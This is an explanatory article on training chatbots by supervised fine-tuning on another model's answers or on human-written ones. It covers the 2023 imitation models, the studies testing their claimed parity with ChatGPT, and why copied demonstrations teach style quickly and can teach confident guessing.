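# Training language models on another model's answers or on human-written ones

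## Two ways to obtain example answers for training a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, starts as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then train it further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with example answers. This second step is called supervised fine-tuning. People can write the answers, or developers can give the prompts to a stronger model and keep its replies. Model replies cost far less, and in the spring of 2023 several groups used them to build small, open chatbots that they reported were close to ChatGPT in quality. Researchers have since studied whether those chatbots had acquired ChatGPT's abilities or mostly its style, and when model-written answers are as good for training as human-written ones.

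### What a base model does with a request

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often something other than an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example in which the prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, produced more requests, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a sensible guess about a web page, since a page with one such request may well be a list of exercises. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back.

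Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trace the base model's failure to follow instructions to its training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. GPT-3 did better when the request came after a few worked examples. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in 71%. InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences as well as on demonstrations, so the demonstrations do not account for the whole gain. Models trained only on demonstrations ranked between GPT-3 with examples and InstructGPT. GPT-3 already had some of the ability to follow instructions, and fine-tuning made it much easier to bring out.

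Most builders of the 2023 chatbots started with LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta released in February 2023. Databricks (2023), a data-software company, described these models as high-quality but not instruction-following.

### The fine-tuning loss

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the base model's next-token objective and changes the text. It also restricts which tokens count. In the notation of Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, slightly condensed, the quantity to minimise is

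$$L = -\sum_j m_j \,\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where $t_j$ is the $j$th token of the prompt and answer laid end to end, $p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that token after all the earlier ones, and $m_j$ is 1 for tokens of the answer and 0 for tokens of the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "Name the capital of Tanzania" and the answer is "The capital is Dodoma". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

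| Token | Part | Counts in the loss? | Model's probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, the, capital, of, Tanzania | prompt | no | any | 0 |
| The | answer | yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| capital | answer | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| is | answer | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Dodoma | answer | yes | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| (marker for the end of the answer) | answer | yes | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The loss is about 3.5, and training adjusts the weights to raise the five probabilities that count toward it. Each prediction still depends on the prompt, and also on the earlier words of the given answer, even where the model would have written something else. In a longer conversation, only the assistant's tokens count toward the loss, across all of its turns.

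The formula contains no term for who wrote the answer or whether it is true. If the demonstration had wrongly given Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, as the 2023 chatbot Alpaca did, the same arithmetic would have raised the probability of that answer. Wang and colleagues applied this procedure to twelve datasets, some written by humans and some by models. Any difference between the resulting models therefore has to come from the text of the demonstrations, meaning the content, length and wording of the answers and the prompts they respond to.

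### Answers from people

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues chose them using a test of their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their skill at spotting harmful outputs. They then trained the contractors, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. At first the contractors also wrote the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to a model that did not follow them. Later prompts came largely from people trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, which is far less text than a base model learns from, but for each one a vetted contractor had to work out what the prompt's writer wanted and then write the answer.

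More than 5,000 Databricks employees wrote the training data for the company's chatbot Dolly 2.0 during March and April 2023, according to Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023). Wang and colleagues count 15,011 examples in the set. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reports that the company turned the work into a game, with incentives for submitting examples and for improving those of colleagues. The chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, conceded that the writers were a skewed sample, since they worked at a technology company, were mostly men, and included very few doctors or musicians. This is a limitation if human writers are meant to bring expertise, because a software salesman writing about medicine may be no more reliable than a model.

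OpenAssistant, a public project, crowdsourced its conversations. Wang and colleagues used a version with 34,795 examples, which contributors wrote from scratch. Its answers are on average more than twice as long as Dolly's, and many conversations have several turns.

### Answers from a model

Model-written data needs prompts too, and a model can write those as well. Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, does it in a loop:

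1. People write a small set of seed tasks, each an instruction with its output. Self-Instruct had 175.
2. The researchers show a language model some of these tasks as examples, and the model writes new instructions in the same vein.
3. The model writes an answer to each new instruction.
4. The new tasks join the pool, and the loop runs again.

Self-Instruct ran this procedure on GPT-3, and Wang and colleagues' copy of the resulting set has 82,439 examples. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) kept the 175 seeds, simplified the process and replaced GPT-3 with a better teacher, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions well. They obtained 52,000 distinct instructions with answers for less than $500, without contractors writing any new answers. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100 more.

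LMSYS, a group from several universities, made Vicuna by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. People had written the prompts for their own purposes, and ChatGPT had written the answers. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) gives the training cost as around $300.

The five public datasets differ in more than who or what wrote the answers. The sizes below come from Wang and colleagues, who used a reproduction of the ShareGPT data and split long conversations into several examples. The last column is calculated from their averages by division.

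| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Examples | Average answer length (Alpaca = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | 15,011 | 1.4 |
| OpenAssistant | crowd contributors | crowd contributors | 34,795 | 3.3 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, from human seeds | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 0.5 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from human seeds | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 1.0 |
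| ShareGPT | chatbot users | ChatGPT and other models | 168,864 | 5.5 |

A model trained on ShareGPT might beat one trained on Dolly because ChatGPT wrote ShareGPT's answers, or because ShareGPT has real users' questions, eleven times as many examples and answers about four times as long. A fair test of authorship has to use the same prompts for both sets of answers, and few comparisons from 2023 did.

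Alpaca and Vicuna are both imitation models: students trained on the text of a proprietary teacher whose weights and training data are hidden. Distillation is the wider term, and in its fuller form the student gets more than text. At each position in an answer the teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Write $q(v \mid t_{<j})$ for the teacher's probability of token $v$. With access to these numbers, a developer can train the student to match all of them:

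$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\sum_j m_j \sum_v q(v \mid t_{<j}) \,\log p_\theta(v \mid t_{<j})$$

In the Tanzania example, the teacher might assign a probability of 0.90 to "Dodoma" and 0.08 to "Dar", and the student would learn both the answer and the most likely mistake from one sentence. With text alone, the student receives only "Dodoma", and the formula reduces to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that outsiders can't see the next-token probabilities, architecture or data of a model behind a commercial interface, so those imitating it had to use its text.

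Gudibande and colleagues also distinguish local imitation, which copies the teacher on one task, from broad imitation, which aims to copy everything the teacher can do. Local tasks include judging the sentiment of tweets and answering questions about things with a Wikipedia page. Broad imitation is much harder, because the demonstrations must cover an enormous variety of requests and the student must behave as the teacher would on requests that no demonstration covered. Alpaca and Vicuna were attempts at broad imitation, each trained on a few tens of thousands of examples.

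OpenAI's terms of use in 2023 barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues gave this as one reason for restricting Alpaca to academic research; LLaMA's non-commercial licence was another. The same clause affected Databricks, which had trained the first Dolly on Alpaca's data for less than $30. When users asked whether they could use the model commercially, the company had to tell them "probably not!" Databricks avoided the restriction by training Dolly 2.0 on data written by its employees. Ghodsi told VentureBeat that the whole community had been "tiptoeing around this". Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT answers that users had already posted in public, so they could be collected without using OpenAI's interface.

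### The parity claims of spring 2023

Alpaca was the first model claimed to match the model whose answers it was trained on, text-davinci-003. Five of the students who developed it compared the two models' answers blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. Taori and colleagues said they were surprised by the result and that the test was limited in scale and diversity.

Vicuna's claim spread more widely because it was a specific comparison with ChatGPT, that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS wrote 80 questions with the help of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, with ten in each of eight categories such as role-play, coding and rough numerical estimation. For each question, GPT-4 compared two chatbots' answers side by side and scored each out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna scored 638 points in total and ChatGPT 693, which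 put Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's score.

The 92% figure is a ratio of two total scores, and it is weak evidence about capability. In the same evaluation, plain LLaMA, the base model with no training to follow instructions, scored 513 points against Vicuna's 694, or 74%. If a model that mostly fails to follow instructions can get three-quarters of Vicuna's score, there could still be a large gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT at 92%. Vicuna's total also fell from 704 when compared with Alpaca to 638 when compared with ChatGPT, so the scores depended on which model it was paired with. Counted by question, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to ChatGPT's or better in 45% of cases. Model judges also have biases, including a preference for long answers. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, but the 92% figure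 spread more widely than these caveats.

A few weeks later, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) published a leaked internal memo that drew on these claims. Its author was a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers, who were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The best small models, he wrote, were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He cited Vicuna, though he called its evaluation method suspect. He also cited Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley, which users had either preferred to ChatGPT or rated level with it more than half the time. Leaving out ties, users preferred ChatGPT slightly more often. His third example was OpenAssistant, which scored 48.3% to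 ChatGPT's 51.7% in human preference. People had written OpenAssistant's training data, so models that had copied ChatGPT were not the only ones that appeared close to it.

Patel and Ahmad published the memo with a note that they disagreed with it. Gudibande and colleagues cite it as a sign of the mood in the industry. To test the premise, they trained their own models to imitate ChatGPT and found that these models learned ChatGPT's style but little of its accuracy.

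## What fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers improved and what it left unchanged

Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published their study in May 2023. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a revised version with extra experiments, appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In both versions, training on a wide range of ChatGPT's answers made the student models much better at following instructions but barely improved their scores on tests of knowledge and coding. Training on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of question did raise their scores on that kind of question.

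### The students, the data and the tests

The students were three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. For broad imitation, Gudibande and colleagues gathered ChatGPT answers that were already public and called the collection ShareGPT-Mix. It had three sources:

- about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, which remained from about 90,000 once the researchers had removed repeated queries and other languages;
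- about 27,000 ChatGPT answers to 24,000 questions from HC3, a public dataset for comparing ChatGPT with human experts;
- 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on two servers of the chat platform Discord.

The prompts were varied. On a measure of shared wording, each query overlapped with its closest match by an average of 8%, compared with 61% in a similarly sized collection of standard language tasks. When the researchers sorted 50 ShareGPT queries by hand, just under a third asked for a piece of writing, 16% were general questions and another 16% were about code. The researchers listed no category for mathematics.

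For local imitation, they chose Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from its validation set, such as who owns the rights to the song "Baby Shark" (SmartStudy). They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of the ten, chosen at random, and asked for similar pairs with answers of a few words, until they had a dataset of about 6,000 pairs, which they called NQ-synthetic.

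The amount of broad imitation data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Meta pretrained LLaMA 13B on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times the largest amount.

Five benchmarks appear in the two versions of the study. *Examples in the prompt* are solved problems placed before the one the model has to answer. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the LLaMA models, calls a test with no examples zero-shot and a test with 1 to 64 examples few-shot.

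| Benchmark | Task | Examples in the prompt | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 5 | both |
| Natural Questions | short factual questions | 3 | both |
| HumanEval | write a Python function that passes tests | 0 | both |
| GSM8K | grade-school maths problems, with written working | 6 | 2024 only |
| CNN/Daily Mail | summarise a news article | 2 | 2024 only |

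A program marks all five, so a confident tone earns no points.

### More imitation data or a larger base model

In one series of runs, the Berkeley group fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on increasing amounts of ShareGPT-Mix. Scores on MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval stayed about level with the base model's or fell below them, as did GSM8K scores in the 2024 version of the paper. But crowd raters judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. In the other series, the group varied the base model, and scores rose steadily from GPT-2 to LLaMA 13B. The group concluded that open models trailed ChatGPT mainly because their base models were weaker, and that developers would gain more from better pretraining than from more ChatGPT answers.

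The MMLU result is the most convincing part of the first series. The researchers took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability, so learning to write long replies like ChatGPT's did not lower a student model's score. If LLaMA had learned much chemistry or law from ShareGPT-Mix, its score should have gone up.

The second series has only three base models, and GPT-2 differs from LLaMA in more than size. It is four years older, so size and pretraining quality changed together. Gudibande and colleagues say they used size as a stand-in for quality. Wang and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of human-written and model-written answers. The last column is an average over six tests.

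| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

Among models of roughly equal size with roughly equal fine-tuning data, those pretrained on more text performed much better. This supports the Berkeley group's claim about base models more strongly than the group's own evidence does.

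### Broad and local imitation on the same questions

On Natural Questions, Gudibande and colleagues compared both kinds of imitation with the untouched base model. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Base model | No imitation | Broad (ShareGPT-Mix) | Local (NQ-synthetic) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

ChatGPT scores 11 points higher than the base LLaMA 13B. Local imitation raises LLaMA 13B's score by 7 points, while broad imitation lowers it by 5. The base LLaMA 7B trails ChatGPT by 14 points; local imitation raises its score by 5 points, and broad imitation lowers it by 7. After broad imitation, LLaMA 13B scores lower than LLaMA 7B does without fine-tuning.

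Training on 6,000 short examples improved results on this test far more than training on nearly 90,000 longer ones. The Berkeley group's explanation is that imitation helps on tasks that the training data covers heavily and does little elsewhere. They therefore thought that broad imitation would need a dataset much closer in scale to those used for pretraining.

The coverage in NQ-synthetic might have taught the student facts, or it might have taught the student to answer in the format the test requires. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer, and the Berkeley prompt called for one or two words. A student that had learned from ShareGPT to reply in paragraphs could give the right answer and still get no credit. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drops after broad imitation to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks.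 NQ-synthetic instead trains the student on the kind of short answer the test accepts. One of its ten seed questions, about a song that Frank Sinatra sang, is also one of the three examples in the test prompt.

Figures from Meta suggest that the form of the answer explains a good part of the gain from local imitation. In *Llama 2* (2023), the base LLaMA 7B model scores 16.8% on Natural Questions with no examples in the prompt, 22.0% with five and 26.1% with 64. Five examples contain almost no facts that would help with other questions, yet they raise the score about as much as local imitation did at the same model size (from 17% to 22%). The base model apparently already had the information to answer more questions than it got right without examples.

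Gudibande and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their description of the set-up does not settle it. They describe a prompt with three examples in the methods section but call the test zero-shot in the caption of the results table. If the base model saw no examples, training on NQ-synthetic may mostly have taught it the format that examples would have shown. If it saw three, the prompt already showed the format, and more of the gain would have to come from something else. The 6,000 generated answers might also contain some facts needed for the test, and the researchers report no check for such overlap. Marking answers correct whenever they contain the right name, regardless of length, would help to separate format from knowledge.

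### Summaries, and a softer conclusion

The ICLR version adds a second local task, summarisation. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT summarise 200,000 passages from a dataset of Reddit posts, fine-tuned LLaMA on the summaries and tested it on news articles. They scored its summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Base model | No imitation | Broad (ShareGPT-Mix) | Local (TLDR-Synthetic) | ChatGPT |
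|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 |

The paper describes the improvement from broad imitation as slight. That is fair at 13 billion parameters, where broad imitation closes 3.4 points of a 12.6-point gap and local imitation closes 6.3. It seems too harsh at 7 billion, where broad imitation gains 6.6 points and training on 200,000 purpose-made summaries gains only half a point more. Only 4% of the ShareGPT queries in the hand-sorted sample asked for a summary, so much of this gain probably comes from the model learning to follow prompts in general. Summarising also needs little stored knowledge, since the facts are in the article.

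ROUGE-1 is a crude measure, and a summary can score higher on it just by being a sensible length. On ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, broad imitation raised LLaMA 13B's score only from 11.6 to 11.9.

The conclusion became milder between the two versions. The 2023 abstract calls model imitation "a false promise". The 2024 abstract describes it as useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs, but as falling short otherwise. Both abstracts recommend building better base models, though the 2024 one calls this a "higher leverage" action rather than the "highest leverage" one.

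### The same base model gained from ShareGPT in another study

In June 2023, a few weeks after the first version of the Berkeley paper, Wang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ShareGPT had improved LLaMA 13B on knowledge, mathematics and coding. They agreed that no open dataset brought a student model close to the best proprietary models. But because the results varied so much between datasets, they thought imitation data could bring significant gains if it covered a wide enough range of skills.

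The paper's main results table and appendix give rather different impressions. This table combines their figures for LLaMA 13B, and asterisks mark those from the main table.

| Test | Conditions | Base | After ShareGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | no examples* | 42.3 | 49.3 | +7.0 |
| MMLU | 5 examples | 46.4 | 47.7 | +1.3 |
| HumanEval | any of 10 attempts succeeds* | 28.6 | 34.1 | +5.5 |
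| HumanEval | single attempt | 16.2 | 16.1 | −0.1 |
| Grade-school maths | 8 examples, with working* | 14.5 | 27.0 | +12.5 |
| Grade-school maths | 8 examples, answer only | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | passage with the answer supplied* | 43.2 | 30.5 | −12.7 |
| TyDiQA | no passage | 11.5 | 7.1 | −4.4 |

The Berkeley group tested MMLU with five examples and HumanEval with a single attempt. Under those conditions, Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ShareGPT changed scores very little at this model size. Most of the apparent disagreement over knowledge and coding therefore comes from how each group ran the tests. Without examples, a base model has to infer from the question alone what sort of reply to give. Either fine-tuning or five examples in the prompt can teach it that, so the examples help the base model more than the fine-tuned one. The drop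 on TyDiQA without a passage is also consistent with the Berkeley drop on Natural Questions, but it is open to the same doubt, because TyDiQA scoring penalises extra words.

Test conditions can easily produce differences of this size. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), which compares many models under one set-up, reports an MMLU score of 38.5 for plain LLaMA 13B, while Wang and colleagues report 46.4. Both tests used five examples. The 7.9-point difference is larger than the 7.0 points that ShareGPT added.

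The maths result is harder to reconcile. Both groups gave LLaMA 13B worked examples in the prompt, yet the Berkeley group found no improvement, while Wang and colleagues saw the score nearly double. Their test had 200 questions, so the model went from 29 correct answers to 54, an increase too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Their larger models also improved, from 36.0 to 47.5 at 30 billion parameters and from 50.0 to 59.0 at 65 billion, but the 7-billion model did not (10.0 before, 9.5 after). On HumanEval with a single attempt, training on ShareGPT made no difference at 13 billion but added 6.1 points at 30 billion and 7.3 at 65 billion. The Berkeley group trained nothing above 13 billion, so they may have stopped just short of the sizes at which broad imitation began to help with code.

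These results still don't support the claims of parity with ChatGPT. Even on the tests that favoured it most, the ShareGPT student scored far below ChatGPT, with 49.3 against 67.9 on MMLU and 27.0 against 76.0 on maths.

The two studies agree that local imitation, which means training on another model's answers for one task, improves performance on that task. Fine-tuning on Code-Alpaca, a set of 20,022 coding examples written by text-davinci-003, raised LLaMA 13B's HumanEval score from 16.2 to 21.3 with one attempt per problem. ShareGPT, which has more than eight times as many examples, had no effect on that score. Code-Alpaca lowered the MMLU score, measured with five examples in the prompt, from 46.4 to 44.3. As with NQ-synthetic, the gain was limited to the task that the data covered.

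### Data and training settings as explanations for the maths result

The two groups trained on different versions of ShareGPT. The Berkeley group removed repeated queries and conversations in other languages, and mixed in HC3 and the Discord exchanges. Wang and colleagues did no such filtering, and their version included answers from other models, which may have been stronger at mathematics than the ChatGPT of early 2023. They trained twice on the set, which by their averages holds roughly 190 million tokens of answers, while the Berkeley group trained once on at most 150 million tokens.

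The training settings differ even more. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Gudibande and colleagues report a rate of 0.002, a hundred times the 0.00002 that Wang and colleagues used for models of this size. A rate that is too high can damage abilities the model acquired in pretraining, which would produce the flat or falling benchmark scores that Gudibande and colleagues saw.

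In the Berkeley data series, the learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 1,000 steps. If each step used 32 full blocks of 2,048 tokens, as the paper's settings imply, those steps took about 66 million tokens, and runs on less data ended before the rate reached its peak. The runs with more data therefore also trained at a higher rate, and harm from the higher rate could have cancelled out a benefit from the extra data. This is a guess from the published settings. Neither group checked this by training one model on one dataset at both rates, and neither swapped the two versions of ShareGPT.

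Fine-tuning on most of Wang and colleagues' twelve datasets lowered scores on grade-school maths and TyDiQA. They suspect that the models forgot skills that the data hardly exercised, since many of the datasets contain few worked solutions and little text in languages other than English. This explanation extends the coverage argument, because it implies that poor coverage can make a student worse than its base model.

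The Berkeley group list three things that could change their conclusions:

- ChatGPT may have seen some of the benchmark questions during its own training, which would inflate its scores. This affects the size of the gap between teacher and student. It does not affect the comparison between a base model and the same model after imitation, on which the main finding rests.
- They only trained students to reproduce ChatGPT's text. A developer could also use ChatGPT to judge or criticise the student's own answers, and train on that feedback.
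- They collected data in simple ways. Choosing queries according to what the student still gets wrong might achieve more with the same number of answers.

The last two limit the finding to one method, copying whatever answers happen to be available, which was also how Vicuna's developers had worked.

### Evidence from stronger base models

LLaMA 13B is weak by current standards, and a better base model might learn more from its teacher. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with a design fairly close to Berkeley's. They took about 450,000 prompts that real users had typed to chatbots, had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct answer them, and fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the answers. GPT-4 then scored each model out of ten on a set of 80 conversations.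 The fine-tuned models got between 6.5 and 7.1, and the teacher got 8.3.

In their study, more data did seem to help. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.20 after training on 49,000 examples, 6.54 on 300,000 and 6.82 on the full set, even though the smaller sets contained only the answers that another model had rated highest. With Gemma-2-27B-IT as the teacher, however, the best 200,000 examples led to a slightly higher score than the full set, 6.50 against 6.40. A model judge gave all of these scores, and the Berkeley group found that neither GPT-4's nor crowd raters' ratings of its students reflected the benchmark results. The scores therefore can't settle whether the newer students became more accurate.

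A second experiment by Ma and colleagues gives more direct evidence about knowledge. They translated the prompts into Japanese, had the teachers answer in Japanese and fine-tuned again, on about 450,000 answers. The students learned to follow instructions in Japanese and could handle science questions, whose answers are the same everywhere, but they still knew too little about Japanese culture. The prompts came from an English-language dataset, so they probably asked about Japan very rarely, and this poor coverage would explain this result too.

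Newer student models don't simply acquire their teachers' abilities either. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) compared many teachers on the same kind of chat data, and the students' benchmark scores did not generally match their teachers'. With the same amount of data, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B did better when the teacher came from their own model family.

The choice of base model still mattered at a much larger scale. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned several recent base models on the same 6.33 billion tokens, about 42 times the Berkeley maximum, without reinforcement learning. On 13 general benchmarks, the developers' own model averaged 81.3, second to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 83.8. It had also ranked second before fine-tuning. On five specialised evaluations it came first, with 28.7 against 20.5, so general scores don't fully predict specialised ones. The experiment varied the base model and kept the answers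 fixed, so it tests only the Berkeley group's second series.

Narrow, carefully checked data still works on strong student models. *CHIMERA* (2026) fine-tuned three small reasoning models on problems with reasoning traces verified as correct. Two Qwen models improved on most of the reasoning benchmarks, and a Llama-based model improved on all six. This is further evidence for targeted data, but it doesn't repeat the Berkeley experiment on base models, because all three models had already been trained extensively after pretraining.

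## Why tone and format are learned quickly and facts are not

Gudibande and colleagues measured the form of their students' answers as well as their accuracy. They compared each answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. Because ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, they also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gave a rough upper limit on how closely a student could match ChatGPT.

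| Measure | LLaMA, no imitation | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
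| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Tone changed quickly. GPT-4 rated 57% of plain LLaMA's answers as authoritative, and 99% of the student's after 20 million tokens of imitation data. ChatGPT's own answers scored 98%, so more data could hardly raise that figure. The student took longer to learn when to use lists. Where ChatGPT had used a list, the student used one 13% of the time before imitation, 50% after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. Learning which requests call for a list is harder than learning to sound confident in every answer. On all five measures, the first 20 million tokens closed more than half of the gap to ChatGPT, while benchmark scores stayed flat or fell.

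### How often a layout and a fact recur

The fine-tuning loss is a sum over all the answer tokens, so whatever recurs across demonstrations gets the most training. Suppose a third of the nearly 90,000 examples in ShareGPT-Mix contain a list. About 30,000 examples then train the student to use lists, in answers about cooking, law and Python, and it can use that layout for any new request. The capital of Tanzania might come up in only one example, which makes "Dodoma" more likely after questions about that capital but doesn't help with the capital of Chad. Some facts do recur in chatbot conversations, but they are mostly facts that also recur on the web, so the base model has probably learned them already.

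The base model has also seen many lists and confident explanations in pretraining. More than half of LLaMA's answers already sounded authoritative before fine-tuning, which only had to make that style the default.

Even the largest imitation dataset was tiny compared with the trillion tokens used to pretrain LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect so little text to make up for what ChatGPT had learned from the web and LLaMA had not.

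### How copying can teach a student to guess

Training on an answer that the student doesn't know may do harm as well as fail to help. Gudibande and colleagues credit this argument to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, computer scientist Yoav Goldberg and researcher Leo Gao. If a demonstration gives Dodoma as the capital of Tanzania and the base model doesn't associate the two names, training can lower the loss either by storing the fact or by making the student more inclined to write the name of some African city after "The capital is". That inclination lowers the loss on every unfamiliar question about an African capital, so training reinforces it far more often than any single fact. The student then names a city whether or not it knows the right one.

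The size of the problem depends on how much more the teacher knows than the student. In an invented example, the teacher knows and gives the answers to 90 of 100 questions, and responds "I don't know" to the other ten. The student knows 40 of those 90 answers.

| Out of 100 questions | Teacher | Student that copies the teacher's answering rate | Student that answers only what it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
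| Answers from knowledge | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| Guesses | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 10 | 10 | 60 |

If one guess in ten is right, the copying student gives 45 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, all in the teacher's confident tone. A better teacher would widen the gap between its knowledge and the student's. Gudibande and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid teaching new knowledge in fine-tuning, which would mean not imitating better models at all.

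The example works the same way if the teacher is a person. Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) is about human experts, and attributes the problem to the demonstrator knowing more than the model. A doctor who could answer 95 of the 100 questions would train the same student to guess on 55. A writer who knew only 30 of them could do the opposite and train the student to say it doesn't know things it does know. To avoid both faults, the writer would have to know what the student knows, which neither a person nor a teacher model can tell from the prompt.

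### Experiments with unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this argument into a prediction they could test. Two of them had also worked on the Berkeley study. They call a question unfamiliar if the base model does badly on it when prompted with a few worked examples. Where a student can't connect question and answer, they argue, it can still learn a "blind guess", the one distribution over answers that gives the lowest loss across all the unfamiliar examples. For supervised fine-tuning this is

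$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} -\log P(s_i)$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples and $s_i$ is the answer given in example $i$. The solution gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. If half of those answers are B and half are C, the best blind guess is 50% B and 50% C. It costs $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per example, compared with $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D.

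Kang and colleagues built this case from MMLU questions and trained Llama 2 7B on it. They trained a second student on data in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. Both students favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first student's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, and the second's towards an even split over all four letters. These guesses depended little on the question and closely matched the mix of answers to unfamiliar questions in the training data.

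They also trained three students on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers the less familiar the questions were. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to each unfamiliar question, and it learned to do the same on unfamiliar test questions. The third was trained on "I don't know" just as often but for randomly chosen questions, and its use of the phrase did not depend on how familiar the question was. So to fix guessing, a developer has to attach expressions of doubt to the questions that this particular student can't answer.

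Reinforcement learning can teach a student to abstain, depending on the rewards. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. Students guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when it scored 0.

### Experiments with unknown facts

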